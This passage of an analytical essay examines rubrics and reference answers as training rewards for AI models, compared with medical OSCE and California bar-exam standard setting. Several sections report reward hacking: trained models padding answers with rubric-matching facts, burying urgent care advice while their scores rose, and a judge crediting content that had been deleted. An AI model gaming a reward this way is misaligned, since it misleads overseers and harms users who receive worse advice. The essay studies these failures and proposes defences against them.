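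Choices that look technical can change who passes. *Assessing the validity of an OSCE* describes a version of the method that uses the midpoint of the rating scale instead of a grade called borderline. In the example, the midpoint is 3, so the pass mark would be 62, and the candidate with 61, whom the examiner rated a pass, would fail. The calculation also treats the steps on the scale as equal, an assumption that *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories* questions. If a clear fail counted as 0 instead of 1, the pass mark would rise from 52 to 55.4, and the borderline candidate with 55 would fail.

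The method also needs many candidates, which *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* identifies as a key limitation for South Africa's small postgraduate exams. An AI developer can meet this need more easily, because a model can produce as many answers as experts have time to rate. Clinicians could give 100 answers an overall rating while a grader applied the rubric to the same answers. The fitted line would supply a pass mark. If it were flat or sloped downwards, the answers clinicians rated higher would not be earning more rubric points, and the rubric would not be worth using.

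*Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs* (Pell, Homer and Fuller) examines candidates who earn high checklist scores but poor overall grades, or the reverse. If such mismatches are common at one station, either the checklist leaves out something that examiners value, or the examiners are judging something they shouldn't.

### Rubrics as rewards, summed or read as a whole

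Gunjal and colleagues compared similar options for training. A language model wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, usually working from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then used them to judge a small Qwen model's answers during training. In one version, GPT-4o-mini checked each criterion separately and a program added up the points. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

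Reading the rubric as a whole gave the best results overall. One of the published medical rubrics may show why. It concerns a patient with severe acidosis whose total bicarbonate requirement is 780 units by the formula, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because rapid correction is dangerous. Under the weights used in training, an answer that meets every criterion except the one on a safe dose scores 0.81. A judge who reads the rubric as a whole can rate the same answer 2 out of 10 because that one mistake is dangerous.

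In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric-based rewards in this comparison used the whole-rubric rating:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Overall rating with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
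| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Compared with an unguided rating, a reference answer adds 7.8 points, a rubric adds 8.1, and a rubric made from a reference answer adds 12.0. The headline gain of up to 31% in the main experiment is measured against the unguided rating, a weak baseline. Gunjal and colleagues describe that experiment's gain over reference-based ratings as small but consistent.

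The model-written rubrics scored slightly higher than the physicians', but this doesn't show that physicians are unnecessary, because the reference answers supplied much of the knowledge and the test used physicians' criteria. In another comparison, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. If that small difference is real, the labels weren't helping the judge.

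GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, which weakens all these scores. HealthBench's main score also adds up points in the same way as a rubric reward, so a model that learned to pad its answers with facts that earn points could score well on it.

### Why training strains a checklist more than an exam does

People adapt to checklists too. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (2023) cites a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist but worse on ratings of broad areas of skill. Students who expected the broad ratings showed the opposite pattern.

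But an exam candidate meets each checklist only once and has limited time, so unnecessary questions take time from important ones. A model can add ten paragraphs in almost no time, and it gets far more practice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge scored 153,600 answers over 300 training steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers to each prompt.

An examiner can also leave a pointless biopsy off the checklist if no sensible student would suggest one. But over thousands of training attempts, a model is likely to find any bad answer that the rubric fails to penalize.

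*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured some of these gaps before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about one point, so smaller changes are probably noise. Naming an item from the rubric without explaining it added 7.3 points. Recommending a risky test that the patient did not need added 0.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9. A model could therefore drop the key advice, mention one extra rubric item and gain about six points.

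Training then had much the effect you would expect from these figures. The summed reward raised coverage, the HealthBench score on the criteria written for each conversation, from 26.6 to 32.1. But it cut appropriateness, the score on the consensus criteria, which the training did not use, from 54.1 to 26.0. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the answer not bury the advice to seek care.

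The judges were models, which is a limitation, and physicians often disagree when they apply the consensus criteria. But random disagreement would not lower one model's score this much. Two judges from different developers also compared answers without a rubric and preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of medical cases.

The damage was much smaller in other fields. In a separate comparison, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the criteria, because naming something is often enough to satisfy a medical criterion, while a science criterion may require a derivation. By that reasoning, a legal rubric full of items such as "mentions the limitation period" would be more vulnerable than one that requires the correct date and how to calculate it.

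### Two defences

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes sorting each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. Each group earns points only when the answer meets all its criteria. Suppose one criterion gives 5 points for sending a feverish newborn to emergency care, which the model does 20% of the time, and another gives 5 for mentioning fluids, which it never does. Under a simple sum, the model gains 5 points if it starts mentioning fluids every time. If the two criteria form a group worth 10 points, it gains only 2 on average (10 × 0.2). Once the model always mentions fluids, learning to give the emergency advice every time adds 8 points with grouping, compared with 4 under a sum.

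The full method, called ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause. If an answer delays urgent care, for instance, that group earns nothing, whatever else the answer contains. The results for the medical model were:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Summed points, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
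| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, judged as a whole | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Limiting length made the answers 42% shorter but hardly improved them, so verbosity alone doesn't explain the loss. Judging the whole rubric at once did about as well as ProRubric, which supports Gunjal and colleagues' finding with a test that can detect padding. In science, though, it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

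None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its original level. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so a model can still raise its score by adding material. The untrained model's high score doesn't clearly make it better, because its cautious answers left out most of what the detailed criteria required. The scores don't show how much completeness should count, so a developer choosing between the two models has to decide.

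Imitating good answers avoided the problem in this case. A model fine-tuned on example answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the untrained model. But a larger model trained the same way lost 12 points on a demanding science exam.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, focus on how well a rubric ranks the best answers. Their analysis concerns training that maximizes reward while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal solution,

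new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 1.0 becomes about 148 times more likely relative to one that scores 0.5. Poor answers nearly disappear, so it hardly matters if the rubric ranks two of them in the wrong order. A mistake among the top answers matters much more, because those are the answers the model will mostly give.

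Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write a rubric, then repeatedly find the two highest-scoring answers in a pool and revise the rubric to capture what distinguished them. For one patient with serious symptoms, the new criterion was that the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. In health, the model trained on the original rubrics beat a stronger model 21.7% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the model trained on rubrics refined using a varied pool of answers. In finance, the rate rose from 37.2% to 49.6%.

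GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so these rates partly measure how well the model learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The gains were smaller on HealthBench, where the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351, and on PRBench's finance tasks, both of which use experts' criteria. In longer training runs, quality still eventually fell, but later than with the original rubrics.

The two defences address different weaknesses and could work together. Zhang and colleagues used a plain weighted average and left better ways of combining criteria to future work. The method matters because, for example, a model could earn the points for their imaging criterion under a weighted average by mentioning a scan somewhere in a long answer.

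### Whose judgment each form uses

Outlier's *How to write rubrics that teach AI to think*, a guide produced with Scale AI, tells rubric writers to make each criterion a yes-or-no check that covers one thing and takes no prior expertise to apply. It recommends replacing "The response is concise" with "The response is 500 words or fewer". This moves the decision about length from the grader, who can consider the particular reader and problem, to the rubric writer, so a grader must fail a 520-word letter on this criterion even if it needed the extra 20 words.

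Criteria that anyone can apply require expert judgment from the author instead of the grader, so the choice of author matters more. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors who write checklists often disagree about what to include and how to weight it, and that tradition, training site and specialty influence their opinions. Graders can partly correct for an author's habits only if they have the discretion to do more than tick boxes.

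Overall ratings leave the decision with the grader. This worked when qualified surgeons rated the surgical residents at eight stations. It worked much less well when the three psychiatrists rated chatbot answers, because each applied a different standard. If the grader is a model, its quirks can affect every answer in training.

When a model judge gives an answer one rating against the whole rubric, experts control only part of the standard. They can write the criteria and call some of them essential, but the judge determines how much missing an essential one lowers the score. The experts could find that out only by testing the judge on sample answers. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights are easier to interpret. In ProRubric, a model sorts the criteria into groups and writes the failure clauses, so it determines which mistakes an answer can't make up for. A physician who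 wrote every criterion might disagree with those choices and would have good reason to ask for a veto.

Professionals can also compare two whole pieces of work without scoring either, as they do in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. This relies most on their judgment, since nobody has to explain what makes one memo better. But they agree only moderately often. When dietitians, psychologists and Ant Group's physicians chose between two answers, two colleagues agreed 70% to 75% of the time, while the law and finance experts who checked single criteria agreed about 80% of the time.

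A comparison also comes without reasons, so a developer can't tell whether the losing memo had a wrong figure or a dull opening. Comparisons are more useful for checking a rubric than for replacing one.

### Testing a rubric against experts before training

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check. The researchers, who work for the investment company Vanguard, trained a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2 according to whether the search returned documents that answered the question, and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria. Before training, they checked that a model judge using the rubric separated strong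 rewrites from weak ones and ranked them in the experts' order.

Adding the rubric to an automatic measure of search quality helped a little. The right document appeared among the top three results for about 74% of questions, compared with 72% for the automatic measure alone. The test used general knowledge questions, though, so it is weak evidence about finance. Bansal and colleagues also checked the rubric against experts' grades that they call "held-out", but they describe using the same sample that had supplied the explanations for the rubric. That makes the check weaker, because a rubric should agree with the grades it came from. The main text doesn't report how closely it did.

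A stricter version would use new answers and new experts. The experts would choose the better answer in each pair, and the developer would count how often the rubric gave that answer the higher score. As with model judges, the natural comparison is how often experts agree with each other. With 100 pairs, a result of 70% is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 80%, so choosing between two decent rubrics would take several hundred pairs.

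The choice of pairs matters at least as much as their number. Gunjal and colleagues compared answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions, and found that rubrics helped judge models of every size, especially small ones. But a deliberately spoiled answer is easier to spot than the weaker of two good ones. In *Chasing the Tail*, the original rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference on 66.2% of pairs from the untrained model but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so the 40.3% shows that the rubrics often failed to separate good answers, not that they did worse than guessing. After refinement, the rubrics still matched GPT-4.1's preference on only 47.9% to 49.2% of pairs.

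A rubric can therefore pass a check on the untrained model's answers and fail once the model improves. Developers could include stronger models' answers in the first check, along with edited answers like those in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example one with the key recommendation removed. They could also pause training at intervals and ask experts to compare the model's latest answers with earlier ones. The first comparison should come early, because in the medical experiments a repeat run of the summed-reward training cut appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

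Bansal and colleagues warn that agreement with experts is not evidence of safety or of fairness to different groups of users. They recommend repeating the check when the field, the documents or the expert panel changes. A new panel may rank the same answers differently, and the developer would have to decide whether the rubric or the choice of panel was at fault.

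## What happens when the standard is wrong, and who corrects it?

A new panel can disagree with a rubric without either being mistaken, but some reference answers are wrong. The person who wrote the answer may have misread a number or applied a rule that has since changed. Reinforcement fine-tuning still rewards a model for matching the wrong answer, and correcting the answer later does not change a model already trained on it.

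### A clinical benchmark with wrong answers

MedCalc-Bench is a public set of about 11,000 tasks in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score, such as stroke risk. Its makers had GPT-3.5 match patients to suitable scores and GPT-4 pick out the relevant facts, then calculated each score with its own script. Anthropic used it as one of two medical benchmarks when it launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026.

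In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025, revised 2026), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited the 1,047 test tasks. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed every reference answer and its derivation, looking up the scoring rules online. At least four of the five flagged 279 answers (26.6%). Five more copies then calculated each score from scratch, seeing only the notes and the question. They reached a clear majority on 887 tasks. On 220 of those, their answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and on another 66 their answer was that the notes didn't contain enough information. Those 286 tasks make up 27.3% of the test set. The similar rates are weaker confirmation than they seem, because a model that misreads a scoring rule once will probably misread it again.

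The errors had several causes. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin, a different blood protein, which gave a physiologically impossible albumin level. A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, counted one component twice. Another task asked for a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but this patient's blood sugar was low. A model should decline to calculate the correction in that case, but the original answer key gives credit only for a number.

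Three of the study's authors, all physicians, then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed cases themselves, with one physician per case and, in most cases, without seeing either earlier answer. Their answers matched the recalculated ones in 37 cases and the originals in 10, so both keys were wrong in at least three cases. If those 50 are typical of the 286, about a fifth of the suspect originals were right, and the audit found errors in closer to 22% of the test set than 27%. But that estimate leaves out the 160 tasks on which the copies of Gemini did not produce a consistent answer, and those probably include more errors.

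When a physician overruled a recalculated answer, the researchers looked for a pattern, and if they found one, they corrected similar answers that no physician had seen. One physician's reading of a scoring rule could thus determine many answers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that several clinicians from different institutions should ideally have labelled each case. Some cases had no single right answer because the notes covered weeks of treatment and the question did not specify which day to score.

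The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the same 4,593 tasks. They based one copy's rewards on the original answers and the other's on the recalculated answers, before any corrections by physicians. Both copies started at 28% on the physicians' 50 cases. Late in training, the copy with the recalculated answers averaged 51.9% and the other averaged 38.4%.

That gap of 13.5 percentage points amounts to about seven cases on which the two keys disagreed sharply. The gap was 8.7 points across all 887 tasks, but there the recalculated answers also served as the test key, which favours the copy trained on them. On related medical tests, the gap was about one point. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain.

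### How much error can training tolerate?

Other researchers have reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the same small model on short programming tasks and deliberately swapped passes and fails in the test results for some groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups swapped, the final score stayed within one point of the score from training on correct results, although at 20% the data are also consistent with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

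A reversed group makes GRPO push the model as hard in the wrong direction as it would otherwise push in the right one. With 20% of groups reversed, the average push is roughly 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its normal strength, so the model still moves in the right direction. With 40% reversed, the average push is only about 0.2 of its normal strength, and performance in the experiment dropped substantially.

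Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that wrong reference answers make trained models less accurate. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, models trained on the wrong answers were 8% to 10% less accurate than models trained on correct ones. They also checked 600 database-query tasks for human errors and had to correct 372. Models trained on the uncorrected tasks were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

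Much of the conflict comes from the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a task came up, so a task whose reward was reversed on one pass usually had the correct reward on the next. A wrong reference answer is wrong on every pass, and they say their controlled experiments do not cover such errors. When they instead used a model as a judge to predict the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a larger judge and 0.704 with a smaller one, compared with 0.900 for the actual results. These were single runs, but they suggest a real judge's mistakes can do more harm than random ones.

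The effect of an error also depends on whether the model can learn it. According to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), training makes a wrong reference answer more likely if the model already gives it sometimes. If the model never gives it, every sampled answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. In arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck, 2026), consistently rejecting correct answers had effects similar to random noise, while consistently rewarding wrong ones could make performance collapse.

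By this reasoning, the impossible albumin level in MedCalc-Bench probably just wasted a task, because a model would seldom arrive at the same number. The faulty coma script is more dangerous because it can make the same mistake for many patients, and a model can learn to copy that mistake.

The wrong mathematics answers in Zhu and Kang's experiment were especially easy for the model to learn because they came from its own earlier attempts. Its average reward was about two and a half times as high when it trained on these answers as when it trained on correct ones. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going better with the wrong answers.

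### How exam bodies catch a faulty key

NCBE may take up to three years to develop a multiple-choice question for the bar exam, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026). Committees of legal experts and two independent specialists in the subject review the question. NCBE then pretests it in a live exam, where typically 25 of the 200 questions are unscored and included only for pretesting.

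Pretesting shows whether people who answer a question correctly also tend to do well on the whole exam. The statistic for this is item discrimination. A criminal law question on California's February 2025 exam illustrates it. Only 34% of candidates chose A, the answer in the key, while 50% chose B. Suppose 300 candidates divided as follows (the split between groups is invented, but the totals match the real percentages):

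| Score on the whole exam | Chose A (the key) | Chose B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 100 candidates | 25 | 65 |
| Middle 100 | 37 | 50 |
| Bottom 100 | 40 | 35 |

In its simplest form, the statistic is the share of the top group who chose the key minus the share of the bottom group:

discrimination = 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15

The State Bar also reported −0.15 for the real question, though testing bodies often calculate the statistic as a correlation rather than a difference. A negative value means weaker candidates did better on the question than stronger ones. If B were the key, the value in the example would be 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. An editor should therefore check whether B is right or whether both answers are defensible.

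The statistic cannot detect a mistake that strong candidates share with the question's author. The State Bar tried out 49 questions in November 2024, before the February exam. Its legal expert later thought that two of the questions that did well might be inaccurate.

Exam bodies can repeat this analysis after an exam and before they release scores. They can then drop a faulty question or give credit for more than one answer. Candidates also notice errors. After the February exam, they complained of typing errors and questions with several right answers. Leah Wilson, the State Bar's executive director at the time, said she had learned of some typing errors only when she "saw it on Reddit", according to Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025). A formal procedure for challenging questions would at least send such complaints to someone who has to answer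 them.

### California's February 2025 bar exam

The State Bar of California wanted to save money by letting candidates take the exam remotely, but the National Conference of Bar Examiners does not allow its questions to be used that way. In August 2024, the State Bar hired the exam company Kaplan, leaving six months to write and check new questions. In October, staff noticed that some topics had too few questions. A programme director in the admissions office then asked ACS Ventures, the State Bar's consultant on exam statistics, to write more.

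ACS wrote prompts for ChatGPT and edited the format of the results but did not check whether they stated the law correctly. It supplied 29 of the exam's 200 questions, including some it had drafted for the November trial.

Panels of lawyers and law teachers reviewed the questions without knowing who had drafted them. But nobody in charge of the exam had approved the use of AI. The California State Auditor found that staff did not tell the executive director, the Committee of Bar Examiners or the board about it, and that nobody now at the State Bar can identify who made the decision. Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025) reports that the state's Supreme Court, which has the final say over the exam, did not know either.

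The legal review was also thin. One expert was responsible for all seven subjects, for which NCBE uses 14 experts, and 23 questions did not go through his regular review. Twelve days before the exam, the State Bar asked him to review all 200 questions. He found 60 that needed minor corrections and six with possible legal errors. Staff had already uploaded the questions and made no changes.

When the State Bar disclosed in April 2025 that AI had been used, Mary Basick, an assistant dean at the law school of the University of California, Irvine, called it "just unbelievable" that non-lawyers had drafted questions with AI, according to a story in Newsday. A commentary in Daily Journal pointed out that ACS, which had written some of the questions, was also responsible for evaluating how the questions performed. ACS did recommend dropping six of its own questions, but a company evaluating its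 own work has a reason to be lenient.

The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score* reports similar average discrimination for all three sources of questions, but only for the questions that counted towards candidates' scores. Adding back the dropped questions, whose figures are in the same document, changes the comparison:

| Source | Questions on the exam | Negative discrimination | Average, scored questions | Average, all questions |
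| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACS, using ChatGPT | 29 | 6 (21%) | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Kaplan | 117 | 9 (8%) | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| State Bar's first-year law exam | 54 | 2 (4%) | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The AI-drafted questions did worse, even though 11 of them were included because they had done well in the November trial. With only 29 questions, the difference could partly be chance. ACS also had less time and less legal knowledge than Kaplan's lawyers, so these figures can't show how well a lawyer with the same AI tool would have done. The auditor did not consider using AI a problem in itself, and the Supreme Court had suggested in October 2024 that the State Bar look into such technology.

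The State Bar dropped 29 questions from scoring: 17 for negative discrimination, eight after further statistical review and four because of legal doubts. This raised the reliability of the multiple-choice section from 0.87 to 0.89. Some of that rise was almost automatic, because the State Bar used the same candidates' answers both to choose most of the dropped questions and to measure reliability.

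On 2 May 2025 the California Supreme Court approved the new scoring but said it remained concerned about how the State Bar had produced the questions. Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025) reports that the court also ordered the State Bar to return to NCBE's multiple-choice questions in July. The pass rate rose from about 36% to 65%, mainly because the State Bar adjusted scores to make up for crashes and other disruption during the exam.

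The State Bar later planned to recruit three experts per subject, and the court approved rules for choosing review panels. The auditor also recommended assigning different stages of exam development to different contractors and requiring a manager's approval before a contractor takes on work outside its contract.

### Versions, records and appeals

AI developers could adopt similar rules for the standards behind their rewards, starting by numbering every version and recording which models trained on it. MedCalc-Bench shows why such records are needed. Starting in November 2025, its makers released two revised versions and then a separate "Verified" one. Ye and colleagues welcome the revisions but say the short release notes do not explain how the reference answers changed or why some tasks disappeared. It was also unclear which version Anthropic had used for its published results, and Ye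 and colleagues had to reproduce them to conclude that they probably came from the original answer key.

A useful record of corrections would state the old and new text of each reference answer or criterion, the reason for the change, and who proposed and approved it. Developers who keep their tasks secret to stop models from training on the test could still publish how many changes they made and why. Outsiders could audit MedCalc-Bench, unlike a private rubric, because its makers had published both the answers and the steps that led to them.

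The record should also include the guideline or law behind each answer, because a correct answer can become wrong when the guideline or law changes. For example, doctors compare opioid doses by converting them into equivalent doses of morphine. Under older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a methadone dose above 60 mg a day was multiplied by 12, so 70 mg was equivalent to 840 mg of morphine. The current multiplier is 4.7, which gives 329 mg. A grader still using 840 mg as the reference answer would reward an answer more than twice the current figure. If the record listed the guideline and its date, a developer could find every affected task as soon as the guideline changed. Some US states still seem to use the older rule, so the task should also specify which guideline applies.

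Changes in wording need an expert's attention too. In *MetaRubric*, a program revises criteria between stages of training. The program may clarify a criterion but not change what the criterion requires. It keeps a revision only if the new version agrees better with reference judgments on separate cases and passes a review of its meaning. One example replaces "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". An answer that only mentions regional differences could pass the first version but would fail the second. The new wording may express what the criterion's author originally meant or add a requirement.

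The physician who wrote the criterion is the best person to ask about it. A developer could tell the author about every proposed edit and allow a week for objections, with another expert deciding if they disagree. Until the edit is settled, the developer could leave the task out of training, as exam boards leave doubtful questions out of scoring. But authors should not have the final say on their own mistakes, for much the same reason that ACS should not have evaluated its own questions. The developer must also still be able to reach the author, which may be difficult when a contractor wrote the criterion through an agency two years earlier.

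Not every correction justifies retraining. A developer could estimate the damage by repeating Ye and colleagues' experiment, training one small model on the old answer key and another on the new one. Each run of a similar size took Plesner and colleagues about 64 hours on a high-end chip, much less computing than retraining a large model would take. The result would be only a rough guide, because a larger model might pick up an error that a small one does not.

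### Why a reward error is harder to undo

An exam board can drop a question with little more than a new calculation. It still has each candidate's answers, and a multiple-choice question is worth a separate point that the board can subtract. Candidates learned the law before the exam, so the faulty answer key did not change what they know.

Deleting a faulty reference answer from the dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it. The error's effect is also hard to remove from the model directly, because each reward slightly changes many of the model's internal numbers, later rewards change the same numbers again, and the answers the model tries later depend on what it learned earlier. The surest remedy is to go back to a copy saved before the model trained on the error and repeat the training from there.

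Continuing to train with the corrected key may not work. Suppose a model uses the old methadone rule 99% of the time. GRPO can reward the new rule only if at least one answer in a group uses it. In a group of eight, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. If the model uses the old rule 99.9% of the time, the chance is below 1%. Training on worked examples of the new rule would help, but only for errors the developer has found.

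Errors in an answer key become harder to find once training starts. Strong candidates in a law exam expose errors in the key because they learned the law elsewhere. A model in training learns from the key, so the better it learns, the more it reproduces the key's errors. Experts, or models that did not train on that key, therefore have to check it.

The grader can also make mistakes. In *MetaRubric*'s experiments, a model's reward rose while three stronger judges found that it satisfied less of the rubric. When another model deleted the content that a criterion required, one of the training judges still gave credit in 82% of cases.

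Exam errors can do lasting harm too. A candidate who wrongly fails may lose a job, and the State Bar of California could only estimate what people would have written if their computers had worked. But it knew who had taken the exam, so it could offer them remedies. According to the State Bar's *Supreme Court Approves Expanding Provisional Licensure Program*, it waived fees for another attempt and, where two graders had marked an answer, counted the higher score instead of the average. An AI developer, by contrast, may not know which users acted on a wrong dose conversion, and other companies may already have trained their own models on its model's answers.

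Once OpenAI's fine-tuning service closes, customers who find an error in their reference answers won't be able to retrain there, even if a model trained on the error is still running.

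## On what grounds can anyone claim authority over the standard?

When California's bar exam went wrong, the state's Supreme Court could order changes, but nobody has a comparable position over the rubrics that train AI models. People who want one can appeal to five grounds: they know the field, they are legally responsible for the outcome, the outcome affects them, the public has given them the job, or they own the system. Each ground supports some of the six decisions better than others:

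| Ground | Who claims it | Decisions it supports best | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Experts and professional bodies | Reference answers and criteria, and who applies them | Choices about acceptable risk |
| Legal responsibility | Firms and licensed professionals that use the model | Which tasks to give the model, and the pass mark for using it | It favours answers that protect the firm |
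| Being affected | Patients, clients and third parties | Which tasks count, and how to weight risks | Technical facts, and conflicts among those affected |
| Public mandate | Regulators, courts and the public | Pass marks, and rules for revision | Detailed criteria, and national borders |
| Ownership | Developers | Running the grader and correcting it quickly | It has no bearing on what good advice is |

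### Does knowing best give anyone the right to decide?

A housing lawyer has an obvious claim to write the reference answer on eviction deadlines, because most tenants would get it wrong. The philosopher David Estlund warns against turning such a claim into a right to rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a 2012 critique, sets out the argument Estlund opposes: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two steps. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some people know better but rejects the third step, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

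Estlund holds that power over people needs a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. A belief in racial supremacy, for example, doesn't qualify. Reasonable people can doubt who the experts are, so expertise alone doesn't meet this test. He thinks a jury's verdict binds people, even when it is wrong, because the trial procedure tends to find the truth.

In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund adds that some people can legitimately be bosses, but that "because I know best" isn't a good enough reason. Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that it is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming its conclusion. The charge of circularity has some force, because the test's result depends on which points of view count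 as qualified, and someone has to decide that.

Estlund writes about governments, which can jail people who disobey. A patient can ignore a chatbot, so its developer needs less justification than a state does. But Estlund says that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, and that nobody can consent to something without realizing it. Patients who use a chatbot seldom know that a rubric shaped its answers, let alone who wrote it, so their use of the chatbot is weak evidence that they accept that person's authority.

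The best reply to Estlund comes from the philosopher Jason Brennan, whom Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan agrees that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to power. But he argues that incompetence can justify withholding it, because people should not have to live under the decisions of those who don't understand the subject.

This reply works well for reference answers. If a lay panel wrote that a tenant has 30 days to respond when the law allows 14, tenants could lose their homes because of the mistake. The reply works less well for weights that depend on people's values. A pregnant woman is at least as competent as an obstetrician to decide how much she should fear surgery, so Brennan's principle gives no reason to exclude her. It also gives no reason to prefer one competent lawyer over another when they would set different penalties for an inapplicable citation.

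### The individual expert

The strongest argument for individual experts is that they notice what nobody has written down. *Position*, a paper about medical AI (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), describes an 87-year-old woman whose heart drug, diltiazem, was making her legs swell. She was taking furosemide for the swelling, which was lowering her potassium. Her physician recognized the chain of side effects, stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI service that bases its answers on guidelines and other medical texts, recommended more furosemide. One case can't show how often this happens, but a rubric written by her physician would have rewarded the better answer.

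The main objection is that individual experts' judgment is hard to verify except by asking other experts. Kaul and Khurshid illustrate this with 5,105 HealthBench items about whether a response was factually accurate. Two clinicians and GPT-4.1 had judged each item, and all three agreed on 66.2% of them. Assuming those unanimous judgments were right, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2%, if it was wrong on all the other items, to 100%, if it was right on all of them. The clinicians' accuracy would be 87.6% in the first case and 78.5% in the second. Both extremes are unlikely, but the labels alone aren't enough to rule out either.

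Contracted experts also depend on the developer or agency that pays them. A psychiatrist who insists on a criterion that the client's model keeps failing may worry about losing future assignments. Whether this changes what experts write is unknown. Independent experts can have conflicts of interest too. A surgeon, for example, may earn more from operating than from advising patients to wait.

### Clinical guidelines as the standard

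Professional bodies can offer a standard that doesn't depend on whom a developer hires. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion risks turning regional biases and individual habits into the standard. They propose basing rewards for medical AI on versioned clinical guidelines. Each criterion would link to a guideline and be weighted by the strength of the evidence under GRADE, a widely used rating system. The scoring would allow exceptions where the context calls for them, and the developer would later take patient outcomes into account.

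As with the opioid rule, the links would show which criteria a revision affects. They would also let outsiders check a criterion against its source. Professional societies and health authorities write guidelines through a formal process that other doctors can criticize. That process resembles Estlund's jury more than a contractor working alone does.

Weighting criteria by the strength of their evidence can undervalue those with high stakes. Suppose a criterion with strong evidence is worth 10 points and one with weak evidence is worth 3. An answer that meets only the first, by giving a diet tip with a small proven benefit, scores 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77. An answer that meets only the second, by warning the reader to treat a rare poisoning as an emergency, scores 0.23. GRADE avoids this problem by rating the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A reward would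 have to separate them too, and someone would still have to decide how many points each combination earns.

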